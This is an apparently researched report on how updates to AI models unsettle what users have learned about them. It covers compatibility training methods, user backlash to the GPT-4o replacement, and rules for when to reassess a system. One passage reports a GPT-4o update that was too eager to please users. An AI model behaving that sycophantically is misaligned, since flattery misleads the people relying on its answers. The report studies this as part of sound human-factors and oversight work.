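The users also formed theories about how each model worked, which often conflicted. One believed the newer model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another trusted the older one to compare whole faces. Two thought hats affected the older model's matches. One found the older model slower, though both retrieved results equally fast. Experience with the site and knowing that something had changed were evidently not enough for users to understand the change accurately.

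### Updates in cars

A driver may discover a change in a car's software while travelling at speed. Mohanty and colleagues describe a driver who received a new test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in September 2023. On the highway, the car suddenly swerved towards the median, and the driver had to take over to avoid a crash. Several other drivers reported similar problems. Such reports show that an unexpected change can be dangerous, but they don't show how often this happens or how other drivers adjusted.

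*How does variation in AI performance affect trust in AI-infused systems* describes a low-risk experiment on a car's voice assistant. Each of 27 participants gave it three batches of ten commands, such as asking it to open a window. Between batches, the researchers said they had upgraded the system, but they had only changed how often it responded correctly, to 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Trust depended on how well the current version performed. The version just before it also had some influence, but the first version had no detectable effect on trust in the third.

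Impressions of older versions thus seemed to fade quickly. But the main effects only just reached statistical significance, and a failed voice command is harmless and easy to notice. The failures also occurred at random, so participants had no pattern of errors to learn. The experiment suggests that trust can recover once performance does, but it cannot show whether drivers would know which situations the new version handles badly.

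### The replacement of GPT-4o

A ChatGPT update in August 2025 drew one of the most widely discussed reactions to a model change. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from the nine days around the change.

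About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion. About 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. The practical complaints are closest to human-factors assessors' concerns. Users had learned the model's quirks, refined their prompts and built workflows around its usual output. One person in a creative business wrote that losing it "without prior notice is a huge blow to business". These complaints fit with Yu and colleagues' finding that when they replaced a model but kept its instructions, the instructions sometimes worked much less well.

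Many people also objected to having no choice. Some argued that paying users should be able to decide which model they work with. The diaries from Civil War Photo Sleuth suggest that such a choice can have practical value, since users found a use for the older model on nearly half of their photographs.

Lai could not determine how common such feelings were. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and few people who were happy with GPT-5 would have used a hashtag calling for the return of GPT-4o. People may also exaggerate their grief or anger in public. Comments from Japanese and English speakers collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) are more mixed. One Japanese user cried all morning, while an English speaker found the new version better at some things and still behind its competitors at others.

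*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) used 668,000 Reddit posts to compare the periods before and after each major model release. After GPT-5 appeared, the share of positive posts about OpenAI's models fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative ones rose by 10.3. Complaints about removed features, worse performance and inconsistent behaviour became more common. Sentiment partly recovered after the release of its successor, GPT-5.1, mainly because people complained less.

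Claude 4 was received much better. After Anthropic released it, the share of negative Reddit posts about the company's models fell by 10.5 points and the share of positive ones rose by 5.3. Much of the discussion was about Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which became generally available at the same time. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the share of negative posts rose by 16 points, largely because the service kept failing under the load of new users. Reddit sentiment thus mixes reactions to a model's behaviour with reactions to outages, prices and publicity. Different people may also be posting before and after a release, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn that Reddit attracts unusually technical users and early adopters.

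Even users who correctly sense a change can be wrong about what it is. Many users who missed GPT-4o called its successors cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that the newer models were less empathetic and rejected it. It also treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. Lai's evidence does not support that description for every user, because some could point to work that had stopped going well. A complaint after an update is a good reason to investigate, but the user's explanation may mislead the investigation.

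### How far do these results apply to professionals?

The experiments used people with no training in the task, and most sessions were short. Wang and Yin's participants typically finished in under 13 minutes. The researchers caution that their results may not hold for experts or for high-stakes decisions such as those doctors make.

There are reasons to expect professionals to cope better than the workers in Bansal and colleagues' study, who could judge an object only by checking it. An experienced doctor may see at a glance that a diagnosis is absurd, whichever version of the software produced it. Wang and Yin cite earlier research in which people who knew enough about the subject adjusted their trust as they watched a system's performance change, while lay users tended to rely on the system too much. But this knowledge protects a doctor only if she still looks closely at the case. If she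 has learned over several years that the system is reliable for a certain kind of patient, she may have stopped looking closely at those cases, where a new error would do the most damage.

Professionals may also take far longer to relearn. In the worst case of the sorting game, nearly one in five of the objects that the worker was used to accepting had become errors, so she would meet the first one after about five acceptances and immediately lose 16 cents. If an update to a medical system introduced an error into one in 100 of the outputs that doctors normally accept, a doctor would accept about 100 outputs, on average, before meeting the first new error, and she might not recognise it. A missed tumour may be discovered only when the patient returns, and a lender may not learn for months that a borrower cannot repay. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people without feedback relied slightly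 more on assistants that were always wrong, which suggests that experience alone may not correct the habit.

These considerations conflict, and a game with abstract objects cannot show which is stronger. The sorting game shows that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse, and why. It cannot be used to estimate how large the loss would be in a particular hospital or how long it would last. That would depend on how often the new errors occur, how soon staff find out about them, and how closely staff still look at the cases they usually accept.

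## Can a model be updated without upsetting what its users have learned?

Developers can limit the disruption by training the new version to keep the old one's right answers, or by updating less often. Both approaches have drawbacks, and even an update that keeps every right answer can leave an assessment out of date.

### Local and global compatibility

Bansal and colleagues represent a user's mental model as a rule, m(x), that is true when the user trusts the system on case x. An update is locally compatible with that user if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. It is globally compatible if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right, regardless of trust. A globally compatible update is therefore locally compatible with every user.

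Suppose one doctor trusts a readmission model only on patients over 65, and a colleague trusts it only on younger ones. If an update introduces new errors only on younger patients, it is locally compatible for the first doctor but not for the second. To satisfy both, the developer would have to find out which predictions each doctor trusts, or give them different versions. Bansal and colleagues think this may be too difficult when a system has many users. The problem still matters because an update that improves a system overall can make it worse for particular people. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) address this in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*.

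Global compatibility requires no knowledge of users, but an update fails to meet it if it introduces a single new error. New errors appear even when a model is retrained with the same design and data. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the first was right and the second wrong in half of those cases, replacing the first with the second would introduce new errors on about 5% of all images. Developers therefore settle for a high compatibility score rather than a perfect one.

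### A penalty for new errors

Ordinary training minimises a loss L that ignores the old version. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

Lc = L + λc · D

D, called dissonance, equals the new model's loss on a training case if the old model got that case right, and zero otherwise. The developer chooses λc, the weight on this penalty. In effect, cases the old model got right count 1 + λc times as much as those it got wrong.

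If two patients both returned to hospital, a change in the weights might lower the first patient's predicted probability of returning from 0.55 to 0.45, which is a new error, and raise the second's from 0.40 to 0.60, which is a correction. The loss rises by 0.201 for the first patient and falls by 0.405 for the second, so ordinary training favours the change. With the penalty, the rise becomes 0.201 × (1 + λc). Once λc exceeds about 1.02, training favours keeping the first prediction correct over correcting the second.

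The penalty doesn't stop every such trade. In the earlier retraining example, one patient's probability fell from 0.55 to 0.45 while another's rose from 0.80 to 0.98. The old model was right about both, so the penalty multiplies the loss and the gain by the same amount, and training still favours the change however large λc is.

Bansal and colleagues also tried two variants that compare the new model's probabilities with the old model's instead of with the true outcome. "Imitation" dissonance does this for every case, so it also pushes the new model towards the old one's mistakes. "Strict imitation" does it only where the old model was right. Either would penalise the change from 0.55 and 0.80 to 0.45 and 0.98. Oddly, the new error adds only 0.020 to the penalty, while the other patient, about whom the new model is only more confident, adds 0.298.

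They tested all three on the reoffending, loan and hospital data by varying λc and plotting performance against compatibility. Over roughly the first half of each curve, compatibility rose with little loss of performance. Beyond that, the loss became clear. The original new-error penalty gave the best results on all three tasks, while the imitation variants did worse because they copied a weak model with unreliable probabilities. *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the longer version of the study, comes with a free Microsoft software library that developers can use to draw such curves for their own models.

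### Better methods for image classifiers

Yan and colleagues got a different result on which penalty works best. They trained the same network twice on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and tried several ways of keeping the second version close to the first. In the table, C is calculated from their error rates, and the last column compares the new version's accuracy with that of ordinary retraining.

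| Training method | C | Accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 0.91 | – |
| Extra weight on cases the old model got right | 0.92 | +1.0 |
| Copying the old model only where it was right | 0.92 | −1.2 |
| Copying the old model everywhere | 0.94 | −0.8 |
| Focal distillation | 0.97 | −0.2 |
| Ensembles of 16 networks, old and new | 0.98 | +4.3 |

The extra weighting, which is the same as new-error dissonance, barely helped here. On a second dataset, of plants and animals, it made the results worse. Yan and colleagues say it is hard to find a weight large enough to help that doesn't also make the network memorise its training examples. The quality of the old model probably explains much of the disagreement with Bansal and colleagues. Their old models had learned from only 200 examples, whereas the old model in this test was as accurate as the new one and therefore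 worth copying.

Focal distillation trains the new model to match the old model's scores in every case, but gives six times as much weight to the cases the old model got right. Yan and colleagues argue that the new model needs the other cases too, because it has to learn the old one's behaviour as a whole. But when they raised the weight from six to 21, accuracy was 3.3 points lower than with ordinary retraining, and C dropped back to 0.90.

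An ensemble averages the scores of several networks, which evens out their individual differences. It gave the highest compatibility but has to run 16 networks for every prediction. *ELODI* (2022) avoids that extra computation by training a single network under an ensemble's guidance.

These gains shrink when an update adds new categories. After Yan and colleagues doubled the categories from 500 to 1,000, focal distillation reduced new errors only from 8.1% to 7.1% of images in the original categories. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* addresses this case by adding a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores during training. To classify images from the old categories correctly, the network must then learn to give those categories higher scores. Developers remove the bonus before the model is used. The network also learns from both the old model and an ordinary retrained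 one.

On ImageNet, this raised C from 0.88 to 0.92, compared with 0.90 for *ELODI*, and overall accuracy stayed at 67%. But the paper's error rates imply that accuracy rose from about 72% to 75% on the original categories and fell from about 63% to 59% on the added ones. Users who had been waiting for the new categories would get less accurate results so that existing users could keep their habits. When the update also introduced a larger network, the method's best C was 0.95 and *ELODI*'s was 0.94, though *ELODI* was about one percentage point more accurate overall.

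### Language models

Organisations often adapt a general language model to their own task by training a small add-on, called an adapter, which they have to retrain if the provider replaces the underlying model. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) trains the retrained adapter further. For each word or word fragment, the adapter learns from the new model if its own prediction is correct, and from the old model otherwise.

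In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the method raised C from 0.86 to 0.92 on a multiple-choice test of language understanding, and new errors fell by 41%. Better accuracy, which rose from 73% to 80%, explains only part of that drop, because errors of all kinds fell by just 24%. The method helped much less when the two versions differed greatly in ability. In one update of Microsoft's small Phi models, new errors rose slightly. In another, accuracy on school mathematics fell by three points with almost no gain in compatibility. The old model had solved only 3.4% of those problems, so there were few correct answers to preserve.

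Other methods avoid retraining. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, set each weight somewhere between its old and new values. They report fewer new errors, no loss of the improved accuracy and no extra computation when the model runs. *Beyond Learning* (2026) explores transplanting parts of a model to restore abilities that an update has damaged.

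*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) presents the most demanding recent test of whether an update changes only what its developer promised. An update for medical questions, for example, should change only the answers to medical questions. The developer declares the intended scope before training, and "leakage" is the share of decisions outside that scope that change after the update, for better or worse. Because the test compares answers from before and after the update, it can be run without knowing which answers are correct.

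Ordinary updates leaked widely, changing many answers outside their declared scope. Training one model on medical questions changed 22% of its medical answers and 10% of its other answers, so only a third of all the changes fell within the declared scope. Accuracy outside the scope rose by about one point, which would have looked reassuring, but 8% of those answers had switched between right and wrong. Another update was meant to move science and technology news into the business category. In the training examples, this always meant changing answer D to answer C, and the model began choosing C more often on unrelated questions too. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the order of the options, leakage fell from 22% to 8%.

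The usual remedies, including weight interpolation and focal distillation, either left too much leakage after such a rule change or removed much of the intended effect. This is consistent with the findings of Schumann and colleagues, because they counted only new errors. The method that worked, "anchoring", penalises the new model for departing from the old model's decisions on questions like those the system receives in use. It is a form of imitation dissonance that doesn't require correct answers to those questions. Anchoring reduced leakage three- to sevenfold for most of the adapter updates. Usama and Qadir could then use a few hundred to a few thousand questions to show that no more than 5% of decisions outside the scope had changed. On one of two models, anchoring also removed part of a small medical improvement.

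Their guarantee applies to choices among fixed options. In open conversation, merely processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's replies, and no update passed. The allowances also add up over successive updates, so at 5% each, the guarantee would be worthless after about 20 updates. Anchoring also treats corrections outside the scope the same way as new errors.

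### Changing the model less often

An organisation that controls its own software can freeze the version it assessed. What users have learned about that version stays valid for the cases they learned it on, but the cases change. Suppose the radiologist's hospital buys a new scanner that produces a fifth of its images, and her program gets only half of those right. If it is still right on 90% of the rest, its overall accuracy falls to 82% without an update that would alert her to the change. A frozen model's compatibility score with itself is always 1, so this decline does not show up in the score. Ong and colleagues' old eye model failed in the same way on scans from unfamiliar devices.

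Compatible training can also preserve outdated answers. After the definition of sepsis changed, some of an old model's right answers became wrong. New-error dissonance stops protecting those answers once the training data use the new definition. Training the new model to imitate the old one on every case, or anchoring to the old model without checking its answers, would preserve them.

A provider can instead let users stay on a named version for a time, which is often called pinning. This gives an organisation time to test the replacement and prepare its staff, but it only postpones the change. Meanwhile, the provider has to run several versions, users miss corrections, and colleagues on different versions may get different answers to the same question. Going back to an old version is also an update for anyone who has learned the new one. When Yu and colleagues moved from Llama 3 to 3.1 with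 fixed instructions, 6.7% of the model's relevance judgements went from right to wrong, compared with 21.8% for the move from 3.1 to 3.

Sheng and Lu tried a compromise in which the old version stays in service for the riskiest 10% of cases. In three examples, the better of two warning signals caught 29–40% of the new errors. But the old version also got some cases wrong that the new one would have got right, so only one example showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so an organisation could not count on doing as well. Its users would also have to learn two sets of errors, and might not know which version had answered.

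If changes are released in fewer, larger batches, users have to relearn the system less often. This also reduces the amount of testing. If every release needed a full FDA-style test with 15 people from each of two user groups, monthly releases would require 360 participants a year and half-yearly ones 60. However, known faults stay in service longer, and an urgent correction may not be able to wait for the next batch.

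Larger updates can also introduce more new errors at once. Yu and colleagues found that, under one set of instructions, 2.3% of judgements went from right to wrong between versions 3.7 and 3.8 of Google's Gemini Flash, which were released within a few months of each other. The share was 28.0% from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. The researchers describe these percentages as shares of the older model's correct judgements, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points in the GPT update, which is possible only if 28.0% is a share of all judgements. GPT-5 mini therefore misjudged nearly half of the cases that GPT-4o mini had judged correctly.

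Skipping a version can still leave users with fewer tasks that the model does worse. In Xu and Wu's mathematics test, the model got reliably worse on fewer problems when going directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol than when going from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 or from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. These studies measured models, so they don't show whether people adjust more easily to one large change or several small ones.

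### Does a compatible update keep the assessment valid?

A compatible update mostly protects the trust that users have rightly learned to place in a system. In the sorting game, that was enough for the worker and AI to perform better together. There is little other evidence from people, because Yan, Echterhoff, Usama and their colleagues measured the models' behaviour but did not test their updates on users.

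None of these methods is designed to keep explanations stable. In Wang and Yin's loan experiments, the compatibility score would have been 1, but changes in the explanations alone affected the trust of participants who had understood the old model. A developer who wants stable explanations has to measure their stability separately, for example by comparing feature attributions between the old and new models.

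An update can also harm a small group, as in the earlier example, where all 60 new errors affected older patients. Usama and Qadir found that an update could appear to have limited effects on average while completely changing the answers in one group of questions. The developer therefore has to calculate the score separately for each group that matters, and each group needs enough cases. Even with no new errors, it takes 59 cases that the old version got right to show with 95% confidence that a group's score is above 0.95, and 299 to show that it is above 0.99.

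The score also does not measure how a system fails. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that a new version should stay consistent even where both versions are wrong, because users may have found ways of coping with familiar mistakes. If an absurd wrong answer becomes a plausible wrong answer, the score stays the same, but a user may be less likely to catch the error. However, a model trained to resemble its predecessor may also inherit its biases, a risk that Echterhoff and colleagues did not test.

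Finally, compatibility does not show users where the system has improved. Suppose the radiologist's program keeps all 90 of its right answers and now also reads four of the ten scans from the old machine correctly. The update is globally compatible, and she and the program together still get all 100 scans right. But she continues to read the old machine's scans without the program, so the improvement saves her no work. An assessor who repeated the original test would find that she now disregards four correct outputs. The first assessment's finding of calibrated reliance no longer holds, even though the update introduced no new errors.

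## Which changes should trigger a new assessment?

Few organisations could afford a full assessment with people after every update. They need a reassessment trigger, which is a rule set in advance for which changes or measurements require a new assessment. Setting it in advance matters because a team with a finished release and a deadline has an incentive to call the change minor. The trigger can be a change that someone declares, a measured change in the model, a measured change in what users do, or a date.

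### Declared changes

The usual starting point is a list of triggering changes. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* names retraining, a changed threshold and a changed mapping of inputs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, adds replaced sensors, network changes, newly discovered hazards, and new tasks, users or ways of interacting. New tasks, users and ways of interacting belong on any human-factors list because they can invalidate an assessment even when the model stays the same.

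*A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) sets the strictest rule, which is that developers should treat any modification as a new version and repeat the measurements from the original assessment. This is reasonable for measurements a computer can make overnight, but much less so for a test with 30 people. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* is more lenient and recommends targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation for changes to the system's core behaviour.

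*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) proposes repeating only those parts of an evaluation whose object, conditions or assumptions an update changes. Suppose a provider replaces the model that drafts a hospital's letters to patients. The hospital can keep its definition of a good letter and its scoring procedure, but it needs new evidence about the letters. By the same reasoning, it needs new evidence about whether staff catch the errors in them. The paper also recommends more retesting where the stakes are higher or the change is more opaque.

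A declared-change trigger lets an organisation act before anyone uses the new version. The list of changes that require an assessment costs almost nothing to maintain, but the assessments themselves are expensive, and many are for changes that no user would have noticed. The list does not catch drift or changes that nobody declares.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for such gaps in the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a list showing which version each general product name currently refers to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A customer who recorded only the name would have missed these changes unless they also read the release notes. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets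 outsiders verify that the model answering their requests is the one covered by the provider's published safety evaluation.

They propose requiring providers to log every change to components around the model, such as its standing instructions, its content filters and the rules that decide which model handles a request. A measured shift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a large shift in capabilities would require a full re-evaluation. This ranking suits safety evaluations, but a human-factors assessor might reverse part of it. New standing instructions that make every answer shorter and more confident could affect users more than a gain in capability they never use.

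### Measured changes in the model

An organisation that can't rely on announcements can measure the model itself. The easiest method is to watch the outputs, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If a program used to flag 10% of patients and now flags 15%, something has changed. But more patients may really be ill, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out that such a shift does not by itself show that performance has got worse.

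Testing each version on the same labelled cases gives a clearer answer. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built automatic rules for approving updates to medical models and tried them on a program that predicts sepsis. They retrained the program ten times, partly on real hospital records and partly on data they altered to provoke particular decisions, and tested every version on the same 4,067 patients. The rules rejected a version if its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it finds, fell below 0.65. The rules sent a version to clinicians for review if its sensitivity fell below 0.66 or was more than 0.015 below the original version's 0.723.

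The seventh update had a sensitivity of 0.702. It passed both fixed limits comfortably but was sent for review because the comparison with the original version showed a drop of 0.021. A trigger that checks only a minimum standard would not have detected the drop.

AEGIS approved the ninth update because it met every condition in the rules. Sensitivity had risen from 0.697 to 0.824 since the previous version, but specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom the program correctly does not flag, had fallen from 0.956 to 0.856. The rules allowed this drop because they required a specificity of only 0.60. The program would now raise false alarms for about 14 of every 100 patients without sepsis, up from about four. Nurses would notice the increase on the first shift and might start to ignore the alerts. A trigger meant to protect a human-factors assessment therefore has to include things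 that users experience directly, such as the number of alerts.

Measurement can also reveal a problem when the software has not changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms. When researchers then ran the same version at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the incoming data differed enough that the system's decision threshold needed recalibration. A rule that requires reassessment only after a declared change would not have prompted that check, although any such rule should cover the recalibration itself.

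The running costs are low once the software is in place, but someone has to keep supplying correct answers. For a disease that takes years to appear, those answers come too late to stop a bad release.

### Measured changes in what users do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists signals that a hospital's safety team could watch, including clusters of overrides, calls to the IT department, the time staff take to process the AI's output, and reports of incidents and near misses. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding before deployment which of these to measure, how often, who is responsible, and what level should trigger action.

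These signals come closest to what a human-factors assessment measures, and they can reveal changes in the users as well as in the model, but they are ambiguous. A rise in overrides may mean that the model has got worse, that staff have become better at spotting its errors, or that they have lost trust in a model that has improved. If people review the output less often, they may have well-earned confidence in it, or they may be letting work through unexamined, which *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) calls rubber-stamping.

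The most harmful case may produce no signal. The imaginary radiologist set aside the program's output on the same ten scans in 100 before and after the update, so her override rate stayed at 10%. Decision times and complaints would probably not have changed either, because her habits stayed the same. Only her override accuracy, the share of her overrides that were justified, would have revealed the problem, by falling from 100% to zero once the program read those scans correctly.

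To calculate override accuracy, an organisation needs the correct answers and a record linking each output to what the person did next. *Adoption Telemetry* notes that working systems often don't record that link, and that someone would have to define the link for each deployment before proposing any threshold.

Users' impressions are another source. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains how the company came to release a GPT-4o update that was too eager to please. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in comparison tests seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. A trigger based on benchmark scores or user approval would not have flagged this update. An organisation could make such remarks a formal trigger, for instance by investigating whenever two experienced users independently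 describe the same change. It would have to expect some false leads, since Mohanty and colleagues' participants did no better than chance at telling whether the model had changed.

Behavioural triggers are a poor substitute for checking an update before release, because the signal comes only after people have begun using the changed system on real work.

### A fixed date

Assessors can also repeat the test every year or every quarter, whether or not anything seems to have changed. A fixed schedule is easy to budget for, and it is the only trigger that doesn't depend on someone announcing a change or choosing the right thing to measure. It can therefore reveal slow changes that nobody expected, such as growing complacency or the loss of experienced staff.

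The weakness of testing on a fixed schedule is the time between tests. If assessors test once a year and a harmful change is equally likely to occur on any day, it will go undetected for six months on average. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a system that passes an assessment in January and then undergoes daily fine-tuning and workflow changes throughout February, well before the next quarterly report is due.

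*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar discussion among 22 experts about estimates of the dangers from advanced AI. The experts could not agree on how often to revise such estimates, but generally thought that substantive new evidence, and not just the calendar, should prompt a revision. A fixed schedule alone risks falling behind when things change quickly and wasting effort when they don't. The same reasoning applies to tests with people and supports using a date as a backstop to the other triggers.

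### Profiles, levels and a threshold

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a more systematic rule for measured changes. They begin with a trustworthiness profile, a list of measurable dimensions that together define what it means for the system to work correctly in its setting. These might include accuracy, stability across groups of patients, security and the effectiveness of human oversight. Each dimension comes with a method of measurement, so at any time *t* the profile is a list of numbers:

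m(*t*) = (m₁(*t*), m₂(*t*), …, mₙ(*t*)).

A second function sorts these profiles into a few discrete levels. In the simplest example, the profile contains only accuracy, and the boundaries between the three levels are 0.68 and 0.90. Crossing a boundary calls for escalation, such as corrective action or a return to the old version. The levels are discrete because, on a smooth scale, small fluctuations near a boundary could trigger repeated reviews.

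Levels are too coarse to protect users' expectations, however. In this example, a fall in accuracy from 0.99 to 0.91 leaves the system on the top level, although it now makes nine times as many errors. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore add a rule for changes within a level:

if Δ(m(*t*₀), m(*tᵢ*)) > ε, disclose the update.

Here *t*₀ is the time of deployment, *tᵢ* is the time of the *i*-th update, Δ measures the distance between the two profiles, and ε is a threshold chosen for the setting. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences on all the dimensions.

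They illustrate the rule with a program that helps emergency doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. New software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, so the provider retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly and the level stays the same. But the program now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients, borderline recommendations flip more often, and experienced staff notice almost immediately that the overnight alerts have changed. The invented numbers below show how the rule could detect these changes.

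| Measure | At deployment | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy for patients over 75 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Share of patients recommended for transfer | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Distance | | | 0.11 |

With ε set at 0.10, the rule fires. If the profile had contained only overall accuracy, the distance would have been 0.01 and the update would have gone unreported, so the formula works only if the profile is well chosen. The measures must also be on comparable scales. If someone added decision time in seconds, an unimportant change from 41 to 43 seconds would count for 2.00 and outweigh all the other measures. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore allow developers to rescale and weight the dimensions.

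Human measures can enter the profile in the same way. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) proposes tracking the share of decisions that a person had a meaningful chance to review or override. If that share fell from 0.95 to 0.80, it would contribute 0.15 to the distance, even if the model had not changed.

### Can a rule for disclosure also trigger reassessment?

Ferrario and Hatherley designed the threshold to decide when to tell users about an update. There is a good argument for also using it to decide when to reopen an assessment, because if a change is large enough that users need to hear about it, their mental models may be out of date. The original assessment tested people whose mental models fitted the old version. Telling users about the change may solve the problem, but assessors need to test them to find out.

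The rule would need changes, because a notice on a screen costs far less than a test with 30 participants, and a threshold low enough for notices would probably trigger too many tests. An organisation could use two thresholds, a lower one for telling users and a higher one for running a new assessment. It could also check with a few users when a threshold is first crossed, and run a full assessment only if that check finds a problem.

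The distance also does not measure whether people can cope with the change. A program that becomes more accurate on every kind of case, without changing how often it recommends anything, might move a long way from its old profile and cause no trouble. Another might move very little on average but fail in the one situation where staff have stopped checking it. The rule is best understood as a reason to doubt the old assessment, and a new assessment is needed to establish whether people still use the system well.

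For reassessment, the starting point for measuring change should also move from deployment to the last assessed version, because the evidence is about that version. Ferrario and Hatherley always measure from deployment. In their illustration, the first two updates stay within the threshold, and the third, fourth and fifth exceed it.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose each release moves the profile by 0.03 in the same direction, ε is 0.10, and assessors retest people whenever the distance from the last assessed version exceeds ε. Figures in bold exceed ε.

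| Release | Distance from previous release | Distance from deployment | Distance from last assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.03 | **0.12** | **0.12** |
| 5 | 0.03 | **0.15** | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.03 | **0.18** | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.03 | **0.21** | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.03 | **0.24** | **0.12** |

A team that compares each release with the previous one would never reassess, however far the system drifted overall. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns of the same problem in the law, where a company can describe each change as immaterial in isolation and so avoid ever examining the combined change. If the team compares each release with the originally deployed version, it detects the drift at the fourth release but then has to test every later release too. If it compares each release with the last assessed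 version, it tests the fourth release and the eighth.

Comparing each release only with the last assessed version can still miss a large change between consecutive releases. Suppose one release raises a measure by 0.09 and the next lowers it to 0.09 below where it started. Both are within 0.10 of the last assessed version, but users who had adapted to the first release experience a drop of 0.18. A careful organisation would therefore compare each release with both the last assessed version and the previous release.

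Whether an update is approved can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. In a second trial of AEGIS, on a program that outlines brain tumours, Afdideh and colleagues required each new version to score at least as well as the last one fully approved. After a version scored 0.742, the rules rejected the next five, which scored from 0.698 to 0.723, even though all five were above the minimum of 0.676 set from the original model. Some of the rejections may have been due to chance, because scores varied widely between patients and the rule left no margin. A rule of this kind stops quality from slipping a little at a time, but it still allows a system to improve steadily until its users no longer know where it fails.

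The cumulative sum chart is a standard statistical tool for detecting small, persistent changes. It adds up deviations from an expected value, so that random variations tend to cancel while a steady shift grows until it crosses a limit. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes its use on programs that read chest X-rays. For each type of finding, the chart signals when a program begins to report it more or less often than expected, after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Because the chart doesn't require release dates, it also suits models that learn online.

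### How large a change is significant?

Yalim and Handley want organisations to repeat their human-factors checks with "every significant update". They concede that deciding what is significant is subjective, particularly for online learning, where a system may drift unnoticed between formal reassessments. Other proposals use a numerical threshold but don't set its value. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on government use of AI, calls for action when outcomes change by more than "some threshold, defined in advance". Ferrario and Hatherley leave their threshold, ε, to be justified case by case.

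A conventional number is not necessarily a sensible one. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives the example of an alert when the population stability index exceeds 0.25 or when accuracy differs by more than 10% between groups. The index compares how cases are spread over a set of categories at two times:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

If a hospital divides its patients into those over 75 and everyone else, and the over-75s used to make up 20%, their share would have to reach about 43% before the index passed 0.25. Staff would have noticed the change long before then.

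A low threshold causes false alarms. If a profile has ten measures, each a proportion of about 90% that the hospital re-estimates from 400 new cases, chance alone would put each estimate off by about 0.012 on average. The ten errors would add up to about 0.12, so with ε at 0.10 the rule would usually fire even when nothing had changed. Staff who investigate a few such alarms will stop taking them seriously.

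Small groups make this worse, and they are also where an overall average is most likely to hide a problem. If a program is right 90% of the time for a group of patients and the hospital checks 30 of them, measured accuracy will fall by ten points or more about 7% of the time by chance alone. With ten such groups, at least one will show a drop that large about half the time. To avoid these false alarms, a hospital can raise the threshold for a new assessment, which risks missing real harm to a small group, or wait for more cases, which lets any harm continue in the meantime.

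Afdideh and colleagues measured this trade-off on real data by testing whether their drift score, which compares incoming patient data with reference data, could tell patients at one hospital from patients at another. At the lower of their two thresholds, the score raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital, though a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could produce the same result. But it detected none of the other hospital's batches of 100 patients or fewer, 11% of its batches of 200, and all of its batches of 500. A ward with 50 suitable patients a week would need ten weeks to collect 500. The score also can't detect concept drift, where the same symptoms come to mean something different.

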